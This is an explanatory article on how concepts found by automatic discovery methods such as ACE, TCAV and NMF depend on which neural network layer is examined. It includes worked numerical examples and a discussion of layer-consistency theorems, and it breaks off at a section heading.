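# How the concepts automatically found in a neural network depend on the layer examined

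## How concepts are found at one layer, and what can change with the layer

Automatic concept discovery methods aim to explain what a neural network has learned. They look for patterns in the network's internal values that recur across many inputs, such as wheels, stripes or patches of grass, and estimate how much each pattern matters to the network's output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for every class on a fixed list. Heatmaps, an older kind of explanation, mark the pixels that influenced a score. A heatmap can show that the evidence for "police van" was in the lower left of a photograph, but not whether it was the tyre, the lettering or the paint.

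A person defines a labelled concept by collecting example images, such as photographs of striped things, and then measures how the network responds to what they have in common. A discovered concept is a pattern that an algorithm finds in the network's internal numbers without labels, and people then try to work out what it represents. In both cases, the analyst has to choose which layer to examine, and the results can differ between layers.

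### Layers, activations and receptive fields

An image classifier computes its scores in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers and passes them on. The numbers a layer produces for an input are called that input's activation at that layer. In a convolutional network, the type used in most concept research, an activation is a grid of H rows and W columns, with D numbers (channels) at each position. Analysts often flatten this grid into one vector of H × W × D numbers and treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two images whose points lie close together are similar at that layer, even if they look different to a person.

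Each number in the grid depends on only part of the picture, its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, each number in the first layer depends on a square of 7 × 7 pixels. Receptive fields grow with depth because every later layer combines neighbouring positions of the layer before. In a network where each layer combines 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, a number in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7. A number in an early layer can therefore respond to an edge or a colour but not a whole wheel, while a number deep in the network can depend on most of the picture. The receptive field only limits how much of the picture a number can depend on, so a deep layer can still carry information about colour.

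The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes choosing a layer *l* as splitting the network into a bottom part and a top part. Concept methods use both parts. The bottom part, *g<sub>l</sub>*, turns an image *x* into its activation *g<sub>l</sub>(x)*, and the top part, *h<sub>l,k</sub>*, turns that activation into the raw score, or logit, for class *k*.

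### Discovery by clustering

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), the method that later work most often builds on or competes with, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They ran it on Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. ACE explains one class at a time.

The method begins with 50 training photographs of the class. A fast segmentation algorithm, SLIC, divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of connected, similar-looking pixels. The coarsest division is meant to capture objects, and the finer ones parts and textures. This gives about 145 segments per photograph, or about 7,250 for the class.

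ACE then passes each segment through the network as a separate image. Inception-V3 accepts only one input size, so ACE resizes the segment to fit and fills the space around it with the grey value that the network treats as zero. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that this distorts the segment's proportions, discards its scale and adds noise. Resizing also let ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice the size of the other, which Ghorbani and colleagues present as a success. Because resizing enlarges even a small patch of texture to fill the input, how fine or coarse an ACE concept is depends on the segmentation as well as the layer.

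ACE then records each segment's activation at one layer, "mixed_8", and clusters the activations with k-means, which sorts points into a preset number of groups (here 25) so that each point belongs to the group with the nearest centre. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also discards rare clusters. A cluster is kept if its segments come from more than half of the 50 photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These sizes presumably refer to clusters before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments.) This filter is meant to remove clusters such as a peculiar patch of grass that fills many segments of a single photograph. The remaining clusters are the discovered concepts for the class.

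ACE's concepts looked coherent to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled ones. Some concepts looked like duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, which ACE returned as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should count as one. The answer depends partly on the layer, because "differently" here means far apart in the activations of mixed_8, and the same segments could be closer together at another layer.

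### Scoring a concept

ACE's last step scores the importance of each cluster using Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an earlier method for labelled concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV.

The procedure starts with example images of a concept *C* and a set of random images. It computes the activations of both sets at layer *l* and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space,

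$$a \cdot v_{C,l} + b = 0,$$

and the vector $v_{C,l}$ at right angles to it, pointing towards the concept's side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). For a labelled concept the examples are images that a person chose. In ACE they are the segments of one cluster. The separation is usually imperfect: Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80–95%.

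The CAV gives a direction, and the next thing to compute is whether a small step in that direction raises the score for the class. For one image *x* of class *k*, with the CAV scaled to length one, the answer is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(g_l(x) + \epsilon v_{C,l}) - h_{l,k}(g_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(g_l(x)) \cdot v_{C,l}.$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score changes as each number in the activation changes. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which the derivative is positive:

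$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with a positive } S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of images in } X_k}.$$

Suppose a layer's activation had only two numbers, and the CAV for "striped" were (0.6, 0.8). Five invented zebra photographs might then give the following.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative | Does the score rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
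| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.14 | no |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | yes |
| 5 | (−1.0, 1.5) | 0.60 | yes |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Image 2 counts as much as image 1, although its derivative is 25 times smaller. If image 2's gradient had been (0.2, −0.2), its derivative would have been −0.04 and the score 0.6. The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the magnitudes instead.

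A TCAV score must be compared with a baseline, because any set of images, even a meaningless one, will produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 0.5. They train CAVs to separate one set of random images from another, call the mean TCAV score of these CAVs the null score, and test whether a concept's scores differ from the random ones at p < 0.01. The null score is often very close to 0.5 but need not be, and each layer has its own. A TCAV score of 0.8 would be well above the baseline at a layer with a null score of 0.5, but only slightly above it at a layer with a null score of 0.75.

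### Discovery by factorisation

Clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, which is awkward when a patch shows both a wheel and the road. The other common approach, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), allows mixtures. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, set it up as follows. They take square crops of the images that the network assigns to a class, which avoids the grey padding, and compute each crop's activation at one layer, averaged over positions. Stacking the *n* results gives a table *A* with one row per crop and one column for each of *p* channels. NMF then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

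$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T},$$

where *W* has *p* rows and *r* columns and *U* has *n* rows and *r* columns. Each column of *W* is a direction in activation space, that is, a discovered concept. Each row of *U* gives the strengths of the *r* concepts in one crop. The algorithm picks the tables that make the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\|A - UW^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2$ as small as possible.

With three channels and two concepts, *W* might hold a wheel direction (2, 1, 0) and a road direction (0, 1, 3). A crop with the activation (2, 2, 3) is then one part wheel and one part road, whereas k-means would have to assign it to one of them or open a new group for the combination. Negative strengths, such as "minus half a wheel", cannot occur, which is much of the reason people find the results readable. The method needs activations without negative values, which many convolutional networks produce because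 their layers end in ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), an early use of NMF on a layer's activations, relies on this property. In that paper, each position in the grid becomes a row of *A*, so the receptive field at the chosen layer directly limits how large a pattern one row can represent.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) treats the two approaches as one factorisation under different constraints. K-means requires each row of *U* to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis requires the concept directions to be at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder computes *U* with a small network and allows only a few non-zero strengths per row. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a 2021 comparison of k-means, principal component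 analysis and NMF on convolutional networks found NMF's concepts the most interpretable. NMF remains in use. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts et al. (2025) describe the same factorisation and an alternative to TCAV for scoring importance, the total Sobol index, which Fel and colleagues also use. It is calculated by varying the strengths in *U* and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept, alone or in interaction with others.

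All these methods take *A* from a layer that someone has chosen, and the constraints on *U* and *W* do not remove the dependence on that choice.

### Where the layer enters

A method like ACE uses the layer for two separate purposes. It judges how similar segments are by their activations at that layer, and it measures how a change in those activations toward a concept would affect the network's output.

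The first thing that can change with the layer is which image segments are similar, so the same algorithm can find different concepts in the same photographs. For example, three segments from photographs of police vans might show a tyre, a round black lamp and a white hubcap. The tyre will be clustered with the lamp at a layer where colour and outline dominate the distances, but with the hubcap at a layer where the distances reflect parts of objects.

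A concept's measured effect on the output depends on the part of the network above the layer. The TCAV score uses the gradient of this part, *h<sub>l,k</sub>*, which is longer for early layers than for late ones. Kim and colleagues interpret scores from layers close to the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. Fel and colleagues argue that directional derivatives become noisier the farther the layer is from the output, because the gradients of neural networks are generally noisy. If they are right, a concept's score could be unstable at an early layer for reasons unrelated to its importance.

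ACE clusters segments and trains CAVs at the same layer, but the two steps can use different layers. An analyst could cluster segments at mixed_8, then take the 40 segments of one cluster and train a CAV on them at every other layer. This would be a same-concept comparison, in which the example images stay fixed and only the layer changes. It works for both labelled and discovered concepts, although most published comparisons of scores use labelled ones. In a re-discovery comparison, the analyst repeats the whole discovery at each layer, so the examples may also change.

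The difference matters as soon as a score moves. Write *T(E, l)* for the TCAV score that an example set *E* gets at layer *l*, and suppose that discovery yields the set *E*₁ at layer 1 and *E*₂ at layer 2. The change in score between the two runs has two components:

$$T(E_2, 2) - T(E_1, 1) = [T(E_1, 2) - T(E_1, 1)] + [T(E_2, 2) - T(E_1, 2)].$$

The first bracket is a same-concept comparison. The second holds the layer at which the score is computed fixed and swaps the examples. Say that a "wheel" cluster scores 0.90 at layer 1 and that the most similar cluster at layer 2 scores 0.60. If the original wheel segments would have scored 0.85 at layer 2, then only 0.05 of the drop comes from measuring the same thing at another layer, and 0.25 comes from the cluster having become something else, perhaps "dark round objects". If they would have scored 0.62, nearly all of the drop comes from the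 change of layer. A study that reports only 0.90 and 0.60 cannot tell these cases apart, and it cannot say whether the network relies less on wheels or whether the algorithm has stopped finding wheels. (The split also depends somewhat on the order of the swap, so a careful study would compute *T(E₂, 1)* as well.)

Another difficulty with re-discovery is that someone must decide which cluster at layer 2 corresponds to "wheel" at layer 1, and there may be no such cluster or several. Same-concept comparisons avoid this problem but miss any concept that appears at only one of the layers, which is often what an analyst running a discovery method hopes to find.

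### How researchers have chosen their layers

Kim and colleagues published scores for labelled concepts at every layer they used for CAVs in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, and at the last three they used in Inception-V3 (mixed_8, mixed_9 and mixed_10). Ghorbani and colleagues chose the earliest of those three, mixed_8, for ACE. They tried the distances in several layers of Inception-V3 and report that earlier layers are better for the similarity of textures and colours, that later ones are better for objects, and that mixed_8 "yields the best trade-off". Neither the main text nor the appendix gives measurements for this comparison, names the other layers they tried, or shows the clusters from those layers. The appendix gives more detail about the choice of clustering algorithm.

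For the claim about textures and objects, Ghorbani and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, but that work measured how accurately a linear classifier recognises labelled concepts at each layer. Colours were easy to recognise throughout the network. However, a classifier can pick out a colour even at a layer that does not place examples of that colour close together, and k-means relies on such examples being close. The choice of mixed_8 therefore rests on an inspection that readers cannot repeat from the published account, though it may still have been a good choice. The results of the ACE experiments, including the 99% in the odd-one-out test, apply to that layer.

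*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool built around ACE and TCAV for people without training in machine learning. Like ACE, it takes 50 images per class and cuts them into 15, 50 and 80 segments, but it explains GoogLeNet, forms 10 clusters instead of 25, and by default reads activations at mixed4c. That is the middle of the nine layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b, that Kim and colleagues plot for GoogLeNet before the logits, whereas ACE's layer, mixed_8, is near the end of Inception-V3. Huang and colleagues give no reason for the default. Users can change the layer in a menu, but this helps experts more than the non-experts the tool is meant for. The default settings produced 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes, and it is unknown how many of them would also have been found at another layer.

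Fel and colleagues criticise fixing a layer beforehand because the choice of layer will "critically affect the concepts that are identified". They say that concepts that are distinct at one depth merge into an unreadable mixture at another. Their method starts near the output and applies NMF again at an earlier layer when a concept is hard to understand.

In some more recent work, the importance score restricts the choice of layer. The method of Grobrügge and colleagues, Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD), finds segments with a large pretrained segmentation model, groups them by their activations in ResNet-50, and represents each concept as a small subspace with several directions. It then divides the class score exactly into contributions from the concepts. This is possible only if everything after the chosen layer is linear, so Grobrügge and colleagues restrict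 their experiments to such layers and list this as a limitation. They suggest that a linear approximation of the rest of the network could make other layers usable. In their test with 41 participants, people matched a highlighted region to the right concept 70% of the time with HU-MCD, against 43% with ACE and 31% with the method that HU-MCD extends. They report no comparison of layers, so the test does not show whether this ranking would hold at a different depth.

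HU-MCD requires a layer followed only by linear operations, and TCAV cannot use such a layer because the gradient of the class score there is the same for every image. In the zebra example, all five rows of the table would show the same derivative, and any single CAV could only score 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out the final convolutional layer of their networks for this reason. For ResNet-50, they work with labelled concepts at a range of late layers just before it, partly because computing CAVs at every layer would take too much computation and partly because they expect activations near the output to be more relevant to the prediction and to represent more complex concepts. Any comparison of HU-MCD scores with TCAV scores therefore has to use different layers.

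Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed papers that apply CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, including work on skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue samples. Almost none checked whether the results depended on the layer, and the few that addressed the issue did so by computing CAVs at more than one layer.

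## What mathematics says about one concept at two layers

Suppose an analyst uses the same images of striped things to train one CAV at each of two layers of a network. To compare the CAVs, it makes more sense to test whether a step along each one changes the rest of the network in the same way than to measure the angle between them, because they belong to different spaces. These spaces often have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the twelfth channel at one layer need not have anything to do with the twelfth channel at the other.

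### Layer consistency

Nicolson and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers, so that an image with activation $a$ at the earlier layer has activation $f(a)$ at the later one. The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent across the layers if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every input. If the equation holds, everything above the later layer receives the same numbers whichever of the two steps the analyst takes, so the outputs are also the same. The definition does not mention labels. It applies equally to the CAV of a labelled concept, the CAV of a discovered cluster and a direction found by NMF.

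Nicolson and colleagues prove that two non-zero directions can be consistent only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = p(a) + Ma + b,$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant vector and $p$ is periodic in $v_1$, meaning that $p(a + v_1) = p(a)$ for all $a$. It is easy to check that such a function does allow consistent directions:

$$f(a + v_1) = p(a + v_1) + Ma + Mv_1 + b = f(a) + Mv_1.$$

The matching direction at the later layer is therefore $v_2 = Mv_1$. (The theorem requires a non-zero $M$, but strictly $Mv_1$ must be non-zero, since a non-zero matrix can still send $v_1$ to zero.) A purely linear $f$ is the special case in which $p$ is constant.

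To prove the harder direction, Nicolson and colleagues differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to $a$. Because $v_2$ is the same for every input, its derivative is zero, which leaves $f'(a + v_1) = f'(a)$. The slope of $f$ therefore repeats with period $v_1$. They then split this slope into its average, $M$, and an oscillation that integrates to zero over one period, and integrate to recover $f$.

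The proof assumes that $f$ is differentiable, and a ReLU is not differentiable at the point where it switches on. The result holds anyway. Pick any matrix $M$ with $Mv_1 = v_2$ and define $p(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then

$$p(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = p(a),$$

so $p$ is periodic whether or not $f$ has a slope everywhere.

Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that a network would compute a periodic function whose period is a CAV. Many image classifiers cannot compute a non-constant periodic function. A network made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling is piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces, so along any straight line it eventually becomes linear. A periodic function that eventually becomes linear must be constant from there on, and because it repeats, it must be constant everywhere. In such a network, exact consistency requires $f$ to be linear along $v_1$ with the same slope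 from every starting point, although it can still be nonlinear in other directions.

Sigmoid functions, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1, fail because taking the step $n$ times would have to change the output by $n$ times $v_2$. Unless $v_2$ is zero, a large enough $n$ would take the output outside that range.

### A one-dimensional example

A network with one number per layer is enough to show the effect of a ReLU. Let the second layer's activation be $f(a) = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, where $a$ is the first layer's activation. The second layer then stays at zero until $a$ passes 1. Let the class score equal the second layer's activation. The concept's CAV points towards larger activations at both layers. Four images give the following values.

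| Activation at layer 1 | Activation at layer 2 | Change at layer 2 after a step of 1 at layer 1 | Derivative of the score at layer 1 | Derivative of the score at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To be consistent, the third column would need to contain a single value of $v_2$. The average, 0.625, has the smallest squared error but is wrong for all four images. The TCAV score is 0.5 at the first layer, where two of the four derivatives are positive, and 1.0 at the second, where all four are positive.

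Both scores are correct. Increasing the second layer's activation would always raise the output, while a tiny increase at the first layer does nothing for the two images below the threshold. The concept therefore helps twice and never hurts at the first layer, although people usually take its score of 0.5 to mean that a concept helps as often as it hurts. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the TCAV score counts a derivative of zero the same as a negative one.

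With one dimension, a random CAV points up or down with equal probability. At the second layer such CAVs score 1 and 0, so the null score, their average, is 0.5. At the first layer they score 0.5 and 0, so the null score is 0.25. The concept therefore scores exactly twice the null at both layers. Its score falls from 1.0 at the second layer to 0.5 at the first because two images there have a derivative of zero for any CAV, so the fall is little evidence about this particular concept.

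### How far the theorem reaches

It is easy to read too much into the theorem, partly because the definition covers every input, while the proof lets $a$ take any value in the activation space. Real images reach only a small part of that space. If every image in the example had an activation above 1, $f$ would just subtract 1, and the directions $v_1 = v_2 = 1$ would be exactly consistent on the data, even though a ReLU does not have the required form.

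Exact equality is also unnecessary in practice. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues scale each step to about 1% of the average length of an activation at that layer, to keep the result within the range that real images produce. With steps this small, most ReLUs stay on the same side of their threshold, and the effect on the later layer is close to $J(a)v_1$, where $J(a)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $a$. This matrix differs from image to image. Consistency is then a matter of degree, and any single $v_2$ fits worse the more widely the effects $J(a)v_1$ scatter around their average. The theorem does not estimate this scatter, so it has to be measured. Nicolson and colleagues found errors above zero in the trained networks they tested.

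Nor does inconsistency imply that two layers will give different TCAV scores. Write $h_2$ for the part of the network that turns the later layer's activation into the class score. By the chain rule, the directional derivatives of one image at the two layers are

$$S_1 = \nabla h_2(f(a)) \cdot J(a)v_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_2 = \nabla h_2(f(a)) \cdot v_2.$$

TCAV uses only the signs of the directional derivatives. Suppose $J(a)v_1$ is half of $v_2$ for one image and three times $v_2$ for another. The two directions are inconsistent, yet the signs agree for both images and so do the TCAV scores. The scores can differ only if the mismatch between $J(a)v_1$ and $v_2$ is large enough, and in the right direction, to change the sign of the derivative for some images. Experiments have found that this happens with some labelled concepts in trained networks, but it does not follow from the theorem.

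(Outside ReLU networks, the implication can fail the other way round as well. If $f(a) = a + \frac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi a)$, a full step of 1 always adds exactly 1 at the later layer, so the steps are consistent. At $a = 0.5$, however, the derivative of $f$ is $1 - \pi$, or about −2.1, so an infinitesimal step lowers the later activation. TCAV takes the infinitesimal step.)

### When everything after the layer is linear

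One kind of layer has a simple enough top part to work out completely. In ResNet-50, only an average over positions and one linear layer follow the last convolutional block, so the logit for class $k$ is

$$h_k(a) = \theta_k \cdot a + \beta_k,$$

with a fixed list of weights $\theta_k$ and a constant $\beta_k$. The gradient of this expression is $\theta_k$ for every image, so the TCAV score of a single CAV is 1 if $\theta_k \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The photographs could be swapped for any others without changing it. The averaging over positions also means that each position in the grid has the same weights, so a CAV that responds to stripes on the left of the picture and one that responds equally strongly to stripes on the right will get the same derivative.

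Published TCAV scores from such a layer may still lie between 0 and 1, for at least two reasons. One is that the software may differentiate something other than the logit. Classifiers usually turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of each class depend on the logits of all the others. The directional derivative of the probability $p_k$ is

$$p_k \left( \theta_k \cdot v - \sum_j p_j \, \theta_j \cdot v \right).$$

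The sum is an average of the concept's effects on all the logits, weighted by the network's class probabilities for this image. The probability of class $k$ rises only if the concept's effect on the logit of $k$ is greater than this average.

In a hypothetical network, a step along the CAV for "hooves" raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 2, and lowers the tiger logit by 1. The network gives one zebra photograph probabilities of 0.6 for zebra, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for tiger. The average logit change, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.1. This is more than the zebra logit's change of 1, because the horse logit rises more, so the zebra probability falls. A second zebra photograph gets 0.6 for zebra, 0.1 for horse and 0.3 for tiger. Its weighted average is 0.5, which is less than 1, so the zebra probability rises. Over these two photographs, the TCAV score is 1 for the logit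 and 0.5 for the probability.

The cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, gives the same result as the probability because it falls exactly when the probability rises. The effect disappears with only two classes, because the derivative of the probability becomes $p_1 p_2 (\theta_1 - \theta_2) \cdot v$, whose sign doesn't depend on the image.

### Averages over several CAVs

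The other reason for intermediate scores is that researchers normally average over many CAVs. Before a linear output, each CAV scores 0 or 1, so the average over $s$ CAVs can be any multiple of $1/s$. If 21 out of 30 CAVs have a positive $\theta_k \cdot v$, the reported score is 0.7. This score is the share of CAVs for which $\theta_k \cdot v$ is positive, whereas at other layers a reader would take it to mean that the concept raises the class score for about 70% of the images.

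This average also depends on how many example images go into each CAV. Schnoor and colleagues model the directional derivative for a fixed gradient as a normally distributed number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per CAV. The expected score is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a weak concept with $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$, this comes to 0.69 with 25 examples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400. Nothing about the network, the layer or the concept has changed. A truly neutral concept, with $\mu = 0$, stays at 0.5 however many examples one adds, because each CAV's vote remains a coin flip.

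Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, explain why using more random images may not stabilize a TCAV score. If the concept's examples stay fixed while the number of random images, $N$, grows, the variances of the CAV and of each directional derivative fall roughly as $1/N$. The variance of the score need not fall, because an image whose derivative is close to zero can keep changing sign. They propose averaging the score over more runs, which reduces its variance in proportion to the number of runs.

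The effect of a slightly different CAV also depends on the layer. If there are non-linear steps above the layer, the gradient differs between images, so the change will usually flip the sign of the directional derivative for only some of them. If the layer feeds directly into a linear output, every image has the same gradient and all the signs flip together, so a borderline concept's score can jump from 0 to 1 between two runs.

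Schnoor and colleagues propose training one CAV on all the examples and replacing each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, so that a derivative near zero counts as about half a vote. Just before a linear output, a single CAV then gives an intermediate score, though this is still not a share of images. Under their model, and with the setting they recommend for calibration, the score is the probability that the concept's true effect on the logit is positive.

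### Importance estimators before a linear output

The constant gradient is a problem for the TCAV score, but it makes other importance scores unusually well behaved. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats the strengths of discovered concepts in an image as inputs to the top part of the network, so it can use importance estimators that others had designed for pixels.

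Write $W_i$ for the direction of concept $i$, a column of the NMF table $W$, and $u_i$ for its strength in the image. With a linear top part, the logit of the reconstructed activation is

$$\sum_i u_i \, (\theta_k \cdot W_i) + \beta_k.$$

Each concept contributes $u_i(\theta_k \cdot W_i)$, independently of the others. Three well-known estimators recover this number. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the concept's strength $u_i$. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from no concepts to the observed strengths. Occlusion removes a concept and records the drop in the output. A fourth estimator, RISE, weakens concepts at random and averages the output over the trials that keep a given concept at full strength. This gives half the contribution plus a constant, so it ranks the concepts in the same order.

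An invented photograph of a police van shows where other estimators depart from this.

| Concept | Strength | Change in logit per unit | Contribution | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Lettering | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Road | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.24 |

The plain gradient, on which TCAV is based, ranks lettering first because it does not depend on how much of each concept the photograph contains. When contributions are independent, each concept's total Sobol index is proportional to the square of its contribution, and the road, which lowers the logit, gets the same importance as the lettering, which raises it. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, scores every concept zero.

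Fel and colleagues prove that the four estimators in the first group are optimal on three benchmarks when the top part is linear. The deletion benchmark removes concepts in order of importance and rewards a fast drop in the logit. In the example, removing the wheel first takes the logit from 3 to 0 and then to −2, while removing the lettering first takes it from 3 to 1 and then to −2. The insertion benchmark adds the concepts back in the same order and rewards a fast rise. Because the contributions add up, taking the largest first is the best order on both benchmarks. The third benchmark removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of their importance scores. This correlation is exactly 1 for the four estimators.

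The proof depends on the contributions being independent, and a single ReLU can break this independence. For example, if the output is $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$ and both strengths equal 1, removing either concept or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two concepts' importance scores therefore sum to 2, twice the drop from removing both.

The guarantee covers only the reconstruction of the activation from its concepts, because all three benchmarks work on that reconstruction. The part that the reconstruction misses can also affect the logit. For NMF at the last layer of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues report a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, where 0 would be perfect. Some of what is missing may be irrelevant to the class, but we can't tell how much from the theorem. The theorem also ranks estimators at one layer and does not compare layers. Someone who wants the most readable or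 the finest concepts could still have reason to use another layer and accept a less reliable importance score.

### Skip connections

Many networks, including ResNet-50 and the transformers behind language models, have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block computes $F(a)$, the next layer receives $f(a) = a + F(a)$. This makes it more plausible that a concept keeps its direction from layer to layer, and methods that learn one dictionary for several layers benefit if it does. A step along $v$ gives

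$$f(a + v) = f(a) + v + [F(a + v) - F(a)].$$

The skip connection carries $v$ forward unchanged, and the bracket is the block's own response to it. The same $v$ is consistent at both layers only if the bracket is zero for every input, meaning that the block does not respond to the concept. A block that has learned to use stripes will respond to them, so the bracket will not always be zero. In ResNet-50, a ReLU also follows each addition, and where the number of channels changes, the skip path itself passes through a convolution, so $v$ does not arrive unchanged even if the block adds nothing.

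However, a concept's direction can change without any loss of consistency. Suppose a layer has two channels and the block adds twice the first channel to the second, so that $f(a_1, a_2) = (a_1, a_2 + 2a_1)$. The direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 2), a turn of 63 degrees. Because $f$ is linear, the two directions are still perfectly consistent, and a step along either one has the same effect on the output. An analyst who looked only at the angle would wrongly conclude that the concept had changed.

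In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured such angles for 17 labelled concepts in 29 language models. Each concept is defined by pairs of sentences, only one of which expresses it, and its direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Henry divided each model's layers into regions around those where the groups were furthest apart, then compared the directions at the start and end of a region. The average cosine was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept were below 0.5. Estimation noise alone would have left the cosine at about 0.97. Two unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.025 (ignoring its sign, as Henry does), so some of the original direction seems to survive.

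These numbers concern text rather than images, and they come from a preprint by a single independent researcher. The preprint's second version withdraws several claims made in the first. The numbers are still good evidence against assuming that a skip connection preserves a concept's direction. They are weaker evidence about consistency, because Henry estimated the direction separately at each layer. A low cosine could mean that the blocks rotated the original direction, or that they left it in place and added new evidence for the concept in other channels.

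## How separability changes with depth

Researchers use "separability" to mean either how accurately a classifier tells a concept's examples from random images, or how accurately it tells apart two concepts that occur in the same class, such as the wheels and lettering of police vans. One can increase with depth while the other decreases. For example, if a late layer packs everything to do with police vans into one small region of activation space, wheels and lettering will both be easy to tell from random images but hard to tell from each other.

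The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that a layer in which concepts can be recognised accurately does not necessarily separate them. The angle between two concepts' directions is also an unreliable measure of separation. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) notes that all the activations of an ordinary network may lie on one side of the origin, which makes unrelated concepts seem to point the same way. For example, two concepts centred at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second channel separates them. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with relative CAVs, which they train on one concept's examples against those of other concepts, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones. In the example above, a relative CAV would point along the second channel, and its accuracy would show how well the layer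 separates the two concepts.

### Telling a concept from random images

Kim and colleagues tested their CAV classifiers at each layer on held-out images. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose towards the output. They call the result a lower-bound estimate of where the network learns each concept. A linear classifier can fail on a concept that the layer represents if no flat boundary separates examples of the concept from other images.

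On this measure, an analyst loses little by choosing a late layer, since objects become easier to read and colours remain readable. Textures follow a similar pattern. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares linear classifiers for texture categories at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several networks. Accuracy was highest at the deep layer in every network except iGPT, where it was highest at the middle layer. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) examines transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of pieces called tokens. It measures the share of a concept's tokens that respond more strongly than 98% of the tokens without the concept. This share generally grew with depth, mostly between the early and middle layers, and then often levelled off.

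Separability does not always rise steadily with depth. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that the language model Gemma-2-2B represents truthfulness most strongly in the middle of the network, while toxicity and sentiment consolidate later. According to *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), a linear classifier's success at one layer of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, may not carry over to the neighbouring layers. Someone who compares only two or three layers of a convolutional network could therefore miss the best one or mistake an irregularity for a trend. Vision transformers change more gradually from layer to layer.

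### Curved boundaries

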